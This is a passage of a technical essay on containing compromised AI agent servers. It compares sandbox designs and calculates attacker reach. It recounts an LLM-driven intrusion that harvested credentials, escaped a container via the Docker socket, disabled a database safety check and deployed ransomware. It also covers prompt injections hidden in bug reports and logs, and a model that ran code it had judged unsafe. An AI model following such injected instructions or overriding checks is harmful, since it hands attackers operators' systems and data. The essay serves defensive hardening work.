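GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on code repositories through the automation service GitHub Actions. In an ordinary Actions job, every process on the virtual machine can read the same environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the company therefore assumes the agent will misbehave and gives it no secrets.

The agent and its shell commands run in one container. Three trusted containers connect it to everything else:

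- The firewall allows web traffic only to listed domains.
- The API proxy holds the model provider's token and forwards requests to the model.
- The tool gateway starts the MCP servers and controls their credentials.

While the agent works, it can read code and issues, but any change it tries to make on GitHub goes into a buffer. After it exits, fixed rules limit the kinds and number of changes, such as at most three pull requests (proposed code changes), and remove secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also describes a separate job in which a model checks the buffered changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. If the check passes, other jobs with the necessary write permissions make the changes.

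This comes closest to OpenSSH's table of requests. The fixed rules can count pull requests but can't tell whether one contains a back door. The checking model might detect one, but an intruder may have written the text it reads, and it uses the same AI engine as the agent. The limits on the kind and number of changes therefore seem more dependable than the model's verdict.

GitHub also warns that the API proxy can't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in its container. So an intruder in the container can use the model at the owner's expense, even though they can't read the model token.

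### The gateway's Docker socket

GitHub's published diagram links the tool gateway to the host's Docker socket, which the gateway uses to start a container for each MCP server. Access to the socket amounts to root on the host, so the gateway has as much power over its machine as OpenSSH's monitor has. The gateway is also more exposed, because it receives web requests from an untrusted agent and passes messages to and from tools, while the monitor in the 2003 paper had about 900 lines of code and answered a handful of fixed requests. A flaw that let the agent run code in the gateway could give it the whole virtual machine, including the firewall and the model token.

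GitHub acknowledges this by listing the gateway among the privileged parts that its guarantees depend on. The staged writes limit the damage. An intruder who took over the machine could falsify the buffered changes and skip any check that runs there, but the agent's job has only read permissions on GitHub, and the jobs with write permissions start later.

The same gateway would be more dangerous on a long-running agent server, because the host would probably serve many users and stay up after the intrusion. An operator building such a server should instead copy Dify's Kubernetes design, in which the exposed service can request a sandbox but can't choose its configuration.

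### Agyn's containers for tools

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs agents on Kubernetes and gives each user's task its own pod. Within the pod, the agent and each MCP server run in separate containers. The containers have separate files and process lists, and communicate over the pod's internal network address. Agyn gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually an MCP server's, and never to the agent's container.

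An intruder in the agent's container can call a tool but can't copy the tool's key. An intruder in an MCP server gets only that server's key. For connections to other services, Agyn gives each agent its own certificate and blocks whatever its policies don't permit.

Benkovich and Valkov write that a compromised MCP server has no view of the agent or of other MCP servers. This is true of files and processes, but all the containers share an internal address, so a compromised server could connect to the other servers and use their tools unless those servers check who is calling. The paper describes no such check. Its evaluation compares lists of features on five platforms, so it doesn't show how well the isolation withstands attack.

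| Design | What the untrusted code can reach | Secrets within its reach | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n, internal mode | Everything n8n can, after escaping the runner's sandbox | All of n8n's | The runner's own sandbox |
| n8n, external mode | The broker, and whatever the container's network allows | The broker's token | n8n, the launcher and the container |
| Dify's code sandbox on Docker Compose | The API, workers and plugin service directly, and the web through a proxy | Shared credentials in the container, after escaping the process's restrictions | Dify's services, the proxy and the container |
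| Dify's agent sandbox on Kubernetes | The agent backend, a proxy, name servers and the public internet | A token for calling the agent backend | The agent backend, the sandbox controller and the cluster |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Listed domains, the model and the permitted tools | No model or tool keys | The firewall, API proxy, gateway, Docker and the virtual machine |
| Agyn | The pod's tools, and services its policies permit | None in the agent's container | The MCP servers, the platform's services and the cluster |

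### AIRecon's unprotected interface

AIRecon is an open-source agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Its design is sensible in principle, because it runs the agent's commands in a worker container and keeps the agent's main loop in an orchestrator on the host.

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) found that an intruder in the worker could take over the host anyway. The worker shared the host's network, and the orchestrator accepted instructions from any program that could connect to it. One of the agent's tools also ran code in the orchestrator instead of the worker. An intruder could therefore pose as the user and have the agent run a program on the host. Putting the worker on a separate network, requiring a login on the orchestrator's interface or moving that tool into the worker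 would have blocked this route.

They examined 12 such agents and reached the host in some form from 10. Three of those 10 had no sandbox. Penetration-testing tools often need unusual network permissions, so these figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary agent servers, but the same mistakes could occur in any of those servers. For example, seven of the 12 agents had rules against dangerous commands or forbidden targets, but the rules checked only the model's requests, so nothing checked the actions of an intruder's code once it was running in the worker.

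### What a split needs

The two sides should authenticate each other's messages, and the runner's credential should be useless for anything else. In OpenAI's Agents API, the program that executes an agent's code gets a key that can only connect environments to the service. OpenAI warns developers that the agent's code can read this key and tells them to keep their main application key elsewhere.

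Authentication alone isn't enough, because a compromised runner can present its genuine key. RedAmon, another penetration-testing agent, gave its worker and its orchestrator the same internal key. Pasquini and colleagues found that code in the worker could use that key to read every user's past conversations, because the server trusted anyone who held the key and didn't check who owned each record. The part that holds authority should accept only the requests a runner needs for its current task, as OpenSSH's monitor does.

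The worker should also treat everything the runner returns as hostile input. Dify's API and workers check the output of its Code node themselves, rejecting text over 400,000 characters and data nested more than five levels deep. These limits prevent a huge result from exhausting memory, but do little to show whether its contents are safe. The worker should parse the result as plain data and never put it into a shell command, database query or template without escaping it. It also shouldn't load a checkpoint that the runner could have written, since an unsafe loader would run the intruder's code in the worker.

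No parser can stop well-formed text from misleading the model. Therefore, actions that could do serious harm need rules outside the model, such as GitHub's limits on pull requests.

Shared folders are an easier way across the boundary, especially if one side can write a file that the other later runs. RedAmon's worker could change server code stored in a folder on the host, so an intruder's changes survived when the operator replaced the container. GitHub's documentation describes a mode in which the agent can write to the host's home and temporary directories. If an intruder changes a script or start-up file there and a program outside the container later runs it, the intruder's code runs outside too. Pasquini and colleagues recommend a single channel that copies chosen files into an isolated directory, where the receiving side can inspect them.

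Each new user should get a new runner, as with queue workers, because even a runner with no secrets of its own has access to the files and text in each task.

### What disposable runners cost

Dify's developers decided against starting a container for every piece of code because of the delay. That delay matters less to an agent, which has to wait for its model anyway, than to a workflow that only reformats text. Starting one runner for each workflow run and reusing it for every step would cut the delay to about a second, with little loss of protection if the steps belong to the same user and handle the same data.

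A warm pool of running sandboxes can hide that second too, but uses more machines. By default, each sandbox in Dify's Kubernetes version reserves a quarter of a processor core and 256 MiB of memory. A hundred simultaneous sessions would reserve about 25 cores and 25 GiB, not including idle sandboxes in the pool. Some clusters don't allow the software Dify needs to create separate containers, so it also offers a mode in which all sessions share one. Dify recommends this mode only as a fallback, and it is unsuitable for a server whose users don't trust one another.

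Agyn saves resources by starting a pod when a message arrives and stopping it after five idle minutes by default. The agent's files remain on a persistent volume, which the next pod for that conversation mounts, so a malicious script left there can survive the pod that created it. Mounting the volume only for the same user's tasks protects other users from the script, but that user's later tasks are still exposed to it.

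Coding agents are the hardest to make disposable because they need compilers, software libraries and a copy of the repository. GitHub found that reinstalling everything inside the agent's container would duplicate existing set-up work and require opening the firewall to more sites, so it mounts the host's programs into the container, which lets the agent see more of the host. With Dify's NVIDIA OpenShell option, by contrast, agents lose their files and installed tools between conversations.

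For a coding agent, the best compromise is probably a read-only image with the usual tools installed and a writable workspace for each task. The operator can keep the workspace until the task ends and discard everything else whenever the runner stops. This will be slower for projects with unusual dependencies, which the agent may have to reinstall.

A coding agent's output also leaves the runner. Pasquini and colleagues warn that an intruder can hide malicious code in a script meant for the user, who may then run it on their own machine with their permissions. Somebody should review such a script before it runs, or run it in another disposable sandbox.

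## The boundaries combined, and tested against a recorded intrusion

Operators usually add these boundaries one at a time, but an intruder can combine whatever routes are left. A strict network policy may achieve nothing if the intruder can also get from the container onto the host. To judge a set of boundaries, an operator has to work out what the server can still reach with all of them in place.

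### How to calculate reach

Reach includes whatever an intruder can use through things found along the way, so it is a closure, the result of applying a rule repeatedly until it adds nothing new. The rule adds a resource if the intruder can both connect to it and unlock it.

1. Start with the compromised server and the credentials it holds.
2. Add every resource that the server can connect to and unlock. A resource with no password, or with a default one, counts as unlocked.
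3. Collect the credentials stored in the new resources, and note what those resources can connect to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from everything collected so far, until a round adds nothing.

In symbols, R₀ contains only the server, and each round gives:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {r : something in Rₙ can connect to r, and Rₙ holds whatever r requires}

The process always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one resource and the number of resources is finite. It assumes that an intruder never loses access once gained. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), which studies diagrams of the paths an attacker can take through a network, calls this assumption reasonable in most cases but not always applicable. For example, it fails if the operator changes a password during the attack. The closure is therefore a worst case for the routes the operator knows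 about.

Security researchers have done similar calculations for company networks for years. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) starts from the first compromised machines, repeatedly adds the machines that their users can log in to, and measures the fraction of the network that ends up compromised. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) automates a broader analysis that also uses published descriptions of software flaws and was designed for networks of thousands of machines. The calculation for one agent server can be done by hand.

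### An example with nine resources

A hypothetical agent server runs in a container, with nine resources around it: the host, PostgreSQL, Redis, an object store (a service that keeps files), a secrets manager, the cloud provider's API, a model provider, a code-hosting service and another team's database.

The server holds credentials for PostgreSQL, Redis, the model provider and the code host. It also has a cloud role that gives it access to the cloud API and the secrets manager. The object store still has its default password, and one of its files contains the password for the other team's database. The operator has mounted the Docker socket, which effectively gives the server root on the host, and the host can connect to everything. To keep the example small, assume that access to the host adds connections but no new credentials, and that the remaining stores hold nothing that gives access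 to anything else.

With default networking, the first round adds eight resources. The server's own credentials open four, the cloud role opens two, the default password opens the object store, and the socket gives access to the host. The second round adds the other team's database, opened with the password from the object store. The third round adds nothing, so the reach is nine resources.

| Arrangement | Added in the first round | Added later | Reach |
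|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Host, PostgreSQL, Redis, object store, secrets manager, cloud API, model provider, code host | Other team's database | 9 |
| Docker socket removed | The same, without the host | Other team's database | 8 |
| Default-deny networking, socket left in place | Host, PostgreSQL, Redis, model provider, code host | Object store, secrets manager and cloud API, then the other team's database | 9 |
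| Default-deny networking and no socket | PostgreSQL, Redis, model provider, code host | Nothing | 4 |
| Both fixes, and code moved to a runner behind a proxy | Model provider and code host, by fixed operations only | Nothing | 2 |

The third row is most likely to surprise an operator. The network policy works as written, permitting only PostgreSQL, Redis, the model provider and the code host. But it can't block use of the Docker socket, because the socket is a file and using it doesn't involve a network connection. Once on the host, the intruder can connect to the object store, the secrets manager and the cloud API, and can then obtain the second password.

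Removing the socket alone lowers the reach by one, and applying the network policy alone doesn't lower it at all, but doing both lowers it by five. An operator who tested each change separately might reasonably decide that neither was worth making.

Simple fixes can also do more than they seem to. If the operator changed only the object store's password and left everything else at its default, the reach would fall from nine to seven. The other team's database would also become unreachable, because its password was saved in a file in the object store. The operator has to know about that file to find this fix.

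The figure of four assumes that the intruder works from inside the server. If the server can still obtain temporary credentials for its cloud role, the intruder could post them to an account at the code host and use them from another computer. The intruder could then reach the cloud API again, and perhaps the secrets manager. A server that isn't allowed to connect to the cloud API doesn't need the role, so an operator who blocks that connection should also remove the role.

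In the last row, generated code runs in a separate code runner, so the intruder starts there. The runner holds no credentials and can connect only to a credential-injecting proxy. The proxy passes on certain requests to the model provider and the code host, such as asking for a completion or opening a pull request, and refuses the rest. The intruder can no longer reach PostgreSQL or Redis because the runner has neither a connection to them nor a password. An intruder who breaks into the agent server itself, either through a flaw in its web request handling or from the runner, still has a reach of four. A flaw in the proxy could also expose both of the keys it holds.

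### What the count leaves out

The count gives a cache the same weight as the database that holds every conversation, though losing the database is much worse. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) instead weights each service by the harm its loss would cause and adds up the weights of everything an intruder can reach.

If PostgreSQL has a weight of 10 in the example and the other eight resources have a weight of 1 each, the default reach is 18. The two fixes together reduce it only to 13, because PostgreSQL is still within reach, whereas the runner and proxy bring it down to 2. Moving the code therefore accounts for most of the reduction by weight, although the two fixes seem to account for most of it by plain count.

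Taipale and Lainio also multiply the harm by the chance that each service is the one an attacker compromises. They replayed recorded service traffic and split the services among as many as six groups, each with its own source of credentials. Expected harm fell by up to 36 percent compared with a single group, within a fixed limit on delay. The risk figures were invented, so the percentage is little evidence of the effect on any real system. Their model also leaves out movement that needs no credential, so it would miss the Docker socket in the example.

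A resource also counts as reached whether the intruder can read one table in it or delete all of it. The count is better for comparing two layouts of the same server than for estimating how much damage an attack would do.

### JADEPUFFER inside the Langflow server

A recorded intrusion from late June 2026 followed much the same course as the calculation. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes it for Sysdig, whose decoy servers recorded the Langflow attacks in March. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for an attacker who had a language model carry out the attack. The model wrote and ran more than 600 scripts. A person still chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack, Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*).

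The attacker got in through CVE-2025-3248, an older flaw than the one in the March attacks. Langflow's function for checking users' code ran whatever it received without requiring a login. Langflow had fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0, and the US government had listed it as actively exploited since May 2025. Updating Langflow or keeping the function off the public internet would have prevented the whole attack. If Langflow had checked code in a separate runner with no credentials and almost no network access, the attacker could still have run code but would have found little there.

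The agent identified the machine, then searched the environment for model keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. As in the March attacks, the container's isolation made no difference to this step. A credential-injecting proxy would have kept the model and cloud keys out of the environment.

Egress rules could not have stopped secrets from leaving at this point. The agent sent each script through Langflow's web interface, and the server could return the output in its reply. A policy that allows an incoming request also allows the reply, so stolen secrets can leave without the server opening a connection of its own. Default-deny egress does help against code that has to contact its owner, as the poisoned LiteLLM releases did.

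Next, the agent copied the contents of Langflow's own PostgreSQL database, including stored credentials, API keys and user records. No network rule could have prevented this without also breaking Langflow. A boundary between processes would have helped, with the database login held by a process that doesn't run submitted code. Encrypting the stored credentials would have helped only if the agent couldn't read the encryption key.

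The agent then scanned the internal network for databases, file stores and secrets managers, and tried default passwords on them. Default-deny egress would have stopped the scan at the edge of the pod.

One of the default passwords opened MinIO, an object store that companies run on their own machines. Its contents included backups and records of how the infrastructure was set up. The agent looked for files whose names suggested credentials and found one with an access key and its secret. The same kind of step leads from the object store to the other team's database in the invented example, although Clark doesn't say what this key opened.

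A network policy might not have protected MinIO. The agent tried to reach it through an internal network name and the loopback address, and the recorded requests that fetched the credentials used the loopback address. Traffic to that address never leaves the pod, so a NetworkPolicy cannot block it. The operator needed to set a real password or run MinIO somewhere else.

Finally, the agent installed a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes. Default-deny egress would have blocked those contacts, and a read-only file system might have stopped the agent from saving the task. Replacing the container would normally have removed the task.

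### The server it was really after

The scripts Sysdig captured show that the agent then moved on to a separate production server running a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that stores settings for other programs. Both were open to the internet. The agent connected from the Langflow machine and logged in to MySQL as root, the account with full control of the database.

An egress rule on the Langflow server would have blocked that connection, but it wouldn't have protected the database, because anyone with the password could log in from any other machine. The important boundary was at the database, whose owner could have refused administrator logins from outside the company's own network.

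The attack on Nacos shows how one good control can make no difference to the outcome. The agent tried several ways in at once, including forging a login token with Nacos's default signing key, which has been public since 2020. The forgery failed, apparently because the owner had replaced the key, and the agent gave up on that approach. But Nacos keeps its list of users in the MySQL database, where the agent already had root access, so the agent added its own administrator there.

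A login to the new account failed. Within 31 seconds, the agent had tested two explanations, rewritten its script and created the account again. An operator can't expect to notice the failure and respond that quickly, so a boundary could help only if it was already in place.

The agent also spent about eight minutes testing whether it could escape the database's container through MySQL's functions for reading and writing files, and looked for a Docker socket there. Clark reports no escape from this server. The agent couldn't have run those tests from a database account without permission to use the file functions.

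It then encrypted 1,342 Nacos settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The script displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so paying wouldn't have brought the settings back. After that the agent deleted whole databases. MySQL blocked one deletion because other tables depended on that database, and the agent turned off the check.

An account limited to reading and changing rows couldn't have deleted a database or turned off a check that applied to the whole server. The owner would still have needed separate backups. Crystal Morin, who works with Clark at Sysdig, said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that the extortion took about 30 minutes. She thinks a good alert could save at least some of the data in that time. That may be true if somebody is on duty, but a team that is asleep would have little time to respond.

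### The Docker socket in the second campaign

After Sysdig published its report, the same attacker returned to the same Langflow server, this time targeting the machine Langflow runs on. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, July 20, 2026) identifies the attacker by the contact address in the ransom note.

The agent again collected credentials from the environment and tried them on internal databases and caches. It then found the Docker socket inside Langflow's container and checked that the Docker daemon was responding. It wrote six scripts, some in more than one version, each correcting a fault in the one before. In less than five and a half minutes, it had a script that could use the daemon to create a privileged container with access to the host's disk and run a program on the host from that container.

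The agent used the daemon as designed and exploited no kernel flaw, so a fully patched kernel would have made no difference. A strict network policy wouldn't have helped either, for the reason given in the third row of the table. Clark says that Langflow doesn't need the socket, so the operator could have removed this route without losing a feature. A Kubernetes cluster that enforced the Baseline or Restricted pod standard would have blocked the container from starting.

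For programs that do need to start containers, Clark recommends putting a relay in front of the socket to permit only the necessary calls. The relay has to inspect the contents of each call, because if it lets the program create containers without checking their settings, an intruder can still create a privileged one.

What happened after the escape is less clear. The agent was trying to run ENCFORGE, ransomware that encrypts about 180 types of file, including the formats that hold trained AI models. It had tried to download ENCFORGE into the container and failed. The cause seems to have been a wrong file name rather than any boundary, because Sysdig's researchers later found the program on the same server under a slightly different name. The finished script was supposed to copy ENCFORGE from the container to the host, but by Clark's own account the program had never reached the container.

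Clark calls the escape "working" but doesn't report any encrypted files. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, he said that the attacker "tried to run ransomware on the host" but that it had no AI models to encrypt. The record therefore supports the claim that the socket gave the agent access to the host, but doesn't show that ENCFORGE did any damage.

Clark estimates that replacing one encrypted model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000. This is a vendor's figure, and no such loss occurred here. The accompanying advice to keep copies of models offline or in storage that nobody can alter is sensible, because the intruder could also have reached backups on a disk attached to the host.

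### How far the record can be trusted

The Langflow server was probably a decoy. Clark's first report says that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it as a captured artifact, and that the agent responded to text planted on the machine. On the podcast, he said Sysdig was able to "seed that system" with directions hidden in ordinary paragraphs, sometimes in rare languages. A simple scanning program couldn't have followed them, so Sysdig took the attacker's visit to the hidden location as evidence of a language model. The server also remained vulnerable to the same flaw after the first report came out, which would be strange for a company's real system.

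If the server was a decoy, Sysdig may have planted the MinIO password, the stored keys and even the Docker socket as bait. The record would still be good evidence of what an attacker does with such things and how quickly, but not of how many real Langflow servers have them.

The second server's status is less clear. Sysdig treats it as a real victim but hasn't named the owner, and knows about the attack from scripts that passed through the Langflow machine. Researchers normally restrict a decoy's outgoing traffic so attackers can't use it against other people, and Sysdig doesn't explain how the Langflow decoy came to be used against someone else's database.

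No one outside the attack seems to know where the MySQL root password came from, either. Clark reports only that Sysdig didn't see the agent take it from the victim's environment. CyberScoop concludes that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, which is plausible but a guess. The password's origin matters for containment because the password is the link between the two servers. Keeping secrets off the Langflow server would have protected the database if the agent found the password there, but no change to that server would have helped if the attacker already had it.

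Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks on running systems, so it benefits when readers conclude they need them. It also gains publicity from its claim to have documented the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent. But most of the fixes in the two reports are free and don't require Sysdig's product, and the reasons for making them are the same whether a model or a person typed the commands.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes a July 2026 break-in that certainly involved a company's production systems. The intrusion started with code running on a data-processing worker and progressed to control of the machine beneath it, theft of cloud and cluster credentials, and access to several internal clusters. OpenAI's models were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

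### A seven-layer design for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design, whose network rules and gateway were described earlier, is probably the most complete published plan for combining these boundaries. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and can choose every tool call and its arguments. Its seven layers cover identity, permissions, code isolation, the network, the tool gateway, data and secrets, and detection. Rules on human approval and spending apply to all seven.

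The design would have closed most of the routes JADEPUFFER used. Its pods must meet the strictest Kubernetes standard, so none could mount the Docker socket. Generated code runs under gVisor or Kata in sandboxes with no credentials and normally no outside access. The tool servers hold the keys and never return them to the agent. The agent's network policy would have prevented the internal scan and the connection to the second server.

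The design relies on the gateway, the policy software, the identity provider and Kubernetes to work correctly. An intruder who exploited a flaw like Langflow's in the agent's process would gain little, but the same flaw in the gateway or a tool server could give the intruder the permissions that the design removed from the agent.

The layers overlap on purpose. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a line in a log file telling any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout service by reducing its running copies to zero. The design's reader agent passes on only a summary of the log. If the main agent still requests the shutdown, the gateway blocks it because its rules forbid the argument in that request. If the gateway is misconfigured, the Kubernetes API blocks the request under its own rule. That rule also applies if the intruder has stolen a token and bypasses the gateway.

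These examples are theoretical. Podala Narasimha calls the evaluation "analytical rather than empirical" and reports no attacks on a working system, success rates or measurements of delay. A table in the paper lists at least two layers that address each of ten kinds of threat, but the ratings are the author's judgement.

Such a table can also hide how the layers depend on one another. For the invented server, it would list default-deny networking as a defence against data theft and a ban on the Docker socket as a defence against escapes, but it wouldn't show that the network defence is useless without the socket ban.

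The paper does propose experiments that could show this. One would plant hostile instructions in a test cluster's logs, tickets and tool descriptions, and count how often attacks succeed with no controls, with each layer alone and with the full set. Another would switch off the layers above each control and check whether that control can stop the harm by itself. The paper also suggests measuring how many approvals people have to give.

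The second experiment is the easiest for an operator to copy. From a shell in a test copy of the worker's container, the operator can try each connection on the list, look for the Docker socket and see which credentials the process can read. The operator adds each success to the calculation as a new starting point and repeats the test from there. This will sometimes reveal a password in a forgotten file, which a diagram of the intended design would not show.

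## What ordinary deployments do

An operator who ran those checks on a freshly installed agent server would probably find most of the boundaries missing. Developers usually ship a configuration that starts quickly on one machine and leave whoever installs it to set up the boundaries.

### Langflow's defaults

Langflow's *Security* is unusually open in describing the product as a code execution platform whose users can run any Python with full access to the server's process, files and network. Langflow doesn't isolate users who share a server process from one another. The settings that control who can see which flow are for convenience rather than security, because a user's code can use the server's database connection directly.

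Langflow's guidance calls for "comprehensive infrastructure isolation" by every operator, but it gives specific steps for this only to companies that offer Langflow to outside customers. Those companies should assume that any code may be hostile and separate customers' processes, storage, network access and databases, and they must enforce logins outside Langflow's container. The advice for a company that runs only its own flows is milder, such as using an API gateway and checking inputs. That seems too mild, because an intruder who exploits a flaw in Langflow gets the same access on either kind of server.

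Langflow's defaults have improved. According to its Docker guide for version 1.13, the official images have not logged visitors in automatically since version 1.11. The operator must set an administrator password, and the old default, `langflow`, is no longer accepted. The server runs under an ordinary account instead of root, and the example Compose file mounts a single data folder and no Docker socket. But requiring a password wouldn't have stopped JADEPUFFER, which got in through a function that needed no login.

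The example file still uses `langflow` as both the user name and the password for PostgreSQL. Outsiders can't try these credentials, because the file doesn't publish the database's port. But the account is a superuser, so code in Langflow could use it to start programs in the database's container. The guide shows how to choose a stronger password, but code in Langflow could read that one as well. The file also doesn't define separate networks.

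Elsewhere in the guide, the command for testing a packaged flow turns automatic login back on and publishes the server's port. This is harmless on a laptop behind a firewall, but on a cloud server without one it would let any visitor run code.

### Ruflo and Paperclip

Ruflo coordinates teams of agents for Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and has more than 66,500 stars on GitHub. The Hacker News reports that its default Compose file exposed a bridge to 233 tools, including a shell, on every network interface without requiring a login. It exposed the MongoDB database the same way. Anyone who could connect to the bridge could run commands in its container and read the model keys from the environment. They could also plant entries in the agents' long-term memory that would influence later answers to other users.

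The security company Noma reported the flaw on June 30, 2026, and Ruflo's maintainer fixed it within a day. From version 3.16.3, the bridge accepts connections only from the same machine by default, the server checks requests to use the shell tool, and MongoDB requires a login. It is unclear how many servers were open to attack, because that depends on operators' firewalls and GitHub stars don't measure installations.

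A server that accepts connections only from its own machine can still be attacked through a browser on that machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* describes three flaws, published by Oasis Security on August 4, 2026, in Paperclip, a platform for running companies staffed entirely by AI agents. In its local mode, Paperclip listened only on the machine's loopback address and treated every request as the administrator's. A hostile web page could use DNS rebinding, in which a domain name changes the address it points to, to make the developer's browser send requests to Paperclip. The page could then import an agent that ran commands on the developer's machine.

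On a Paperclip server with logins, an outsider could register without confirming an email address, approve their own request for a powerful key, and import an agent set to run a command of their choice. A Paperclip feature called the process adapter then ran the command with the server's own operating-system rights. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that only the authorization checks in front of this feature kept outsiders from executing code.

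Paperclip's developers fixed those checks. Version 2026.416.0 lets only the server's administrators import a new company, and version 0.3.1 checks host names in local mode. Neither article mentions any change to the permissions that agents' commands run with.

### Dify's shared passwords

Dify's defaults improved during 2026. In May, its settings gave PostgreSQL the account name `postgres`, and PostgreSQL and Redis shared a password printed in the documentation. The example settings also contained a ready-made key for signing login tokens. An attacker who knew that key could probably have forged logins on any server whose operator hadn't replaced it. JADEPUFFER attempted the same kind of forgery with Nacos.

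By November, Dify's start-up guide told operators not to change that key, because Dify now generates a random one at first start. Operators still have to replace the other "bundled development credentials" before letting anyone else use the server. The published password remains in Dify's default Redis address for background jobs.

Sonatype's *CVE-2025-56157* lists Dify's default database credentials as a vulnerability in versions up to 1.5.1. It includes Dify's reply that its Docker configuration hasn't exposed PostgreSQL's port by default since version 1.0.1. That default helps protect the database against outsiders, but not against foreign code in a container on the same network. Dify now advises operators to restrict access to the database, Redis and the code sandbox within the private network as well.

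| Project | Earlier default | Change | What code in the server can probably still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Automatic login | Official images require a password | A database superuser login, and the server's files and network |
| Ruflo | Tool bridge and MongoDB open on every network interface | Bridge limited to the same machine, MongoDB login required | Model keys in the environment |
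| Paperclip | A newly registered user could import an agent that runs commands | New-company imports require an administrator | The server's own operating-system rights |
| Dify | A signing key printed in the example settings | A random key for each installation | The server's database and Redis logins |

These changes make it harder for outsiders to get in but do little to limit what foreign code can reach once it is running.

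### IBM's tests of two proprietary systems

Companies that sell agent systems have stricter coding standards and review their products before release, so they might be expected to do better. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary systems in 2025, without naming the products.

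One was an assistant that finds and fixes bugs in GitHub repositories. A developer starts it by adding a tag to a bug report, and its agents search a copy of the code and propose a repair. The testers had the assistant's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack. The assistant could run shell commands only from a permitted list and without certain dangerous options.

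Several commands on the list could start other programs, much as in Flowise. The testers found that anyone allowed to open a bug report could hide instructions in it with formatting that GitHub doesn't display. When a developer tagged the report, the agents followed the instructions and ran the attacker's commands on the company's servers.

The container did little to limit the damage. The testers connected from it to their own server on the internet and gained interactive control. The container could also read cloud storage holding copies of other repositories that used the assistant, so a report on one project could expose another project's private code. The company did keep the models on separate, isolated machines.

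The other product, a platform for building chatbot agents, let users run Python and write their own tools, so the testers concentrated on what that code could reach. Its container had unrestricted internet access, few blocked system calls and access to sensitive resources on the host. It also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files persisted from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read another's.

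The platform's model offered little protection. It identified one program as unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. Users could also bypass the model by running their tools from a debugging screen.

Two products are too few to estimate how common these faults are. The testers also had access to the source code, which helped them but may not have been decisive. The bug-fixing assistant posted detailed feedback even when an attack failed, so an outsider could have practised on their own repository.

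### The reasons the developers gave

Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what protection they had relied on. The team behind the bug-fixing assistant argued that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This defence is weak because even users who read every report carefully couldn't see the hidden instructions.

The same team had relied on its list of permitted commands, compiled largely from those the assistant used often in benchmark tests. Choosing commands this way helps keep an agent working, but it is a poor way to judge what an attacker could do. The program also skipped its check for forbidden commands whenever it found a permitted one, so an attacker could append a forbidden command to a permitted one.

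The developers had also trusted the company's cloud infrastructure because it already hosted other applications safely. Its monitoring didn't flag the attack, since the traffic came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address. Trusting existing infrastructure is probably the easiest mistake to repeat, since infrastructure that is adequate for programs that do a few known things can be unsuitable for one that writes new programs at a stranger's request.

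The agent-building platform had few restrictions because its developers regarded it as a playground. They assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. But users could publish their agents at a public address from the same platform without adding any.

### Whether practice has improved since

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026, to find out whether agents had become safer since those tests. OpenClaw has more defences than either product they had attacked. It limits who can give it instructions and which tools it can use, and it can run tools in containers.

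OpenClaw's main session runs outside any sandbox by default, with all the rights of the user who started it. A prompt injection could therefore lead OpenClaw to change its own settings or code and turn off its defences. Eykholt and colleagues also warn that its many overlapping permission lists are hard to understand, so users may weaken them by accident.

This review can't answer their question because they didn't retest either of the 2025 products, and OpenClaw is a different kind of software, built for one person instead of many customers. Their recommendation is more useful. They want researchers to supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple API call. This fits their finding that the developers they questioned had thought about security but chosen protections that didn't work.

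### Network policies in 287 applications

*Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source Kubernetes applications from six organisations. All of them came as Helm charts, which are packages of Kubernetes settings. The researchers read each chart, installed it on an empty cluster and recorded which ports it opened.

In 241 of the applications, or 84 percent, the chart either had no network policy or left its policy turned off. Eleven applications were misconfigured to use the host's network.

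The results depended on who the chart was for. Bitnami and Banzai Cloud publish charts for other people to use, and 207 of their 209 charts had no active policy. Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency write charts for their own software, and only 2 of their 46 charts lacked an active policy. Bitnami had written policies for 48 of its charts but turned them on in only 2.

Some maintainers defended leaving policies out. One agreed that users should have them but doubted that they belonged in the chart, "as they are so specific to each user". This is partly right, since a chart's author can't know which outside services a company uses. But the author knows which parts of the application need its database, and could include a rule, enabled by default, that limits database access to those parts.

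A policy can also be too loose. Bufalino and colleagues turned on the policies in all 101 charts that had any, and in 18 of those charts the misconfigured ports could still receive connections. In some cases the policy was strict but had no effect because the pod was on the host's network.

The study examined charts as downloaded, and some operators may have added network rules afterward. It also left out applications that needed special settings or a particular cloud provider, and its sample wasn't chosen to represent agent servers. Even so, an agent server installed from a typical shared chart would probably start without network restrictions.

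### Faults that survive into finished software

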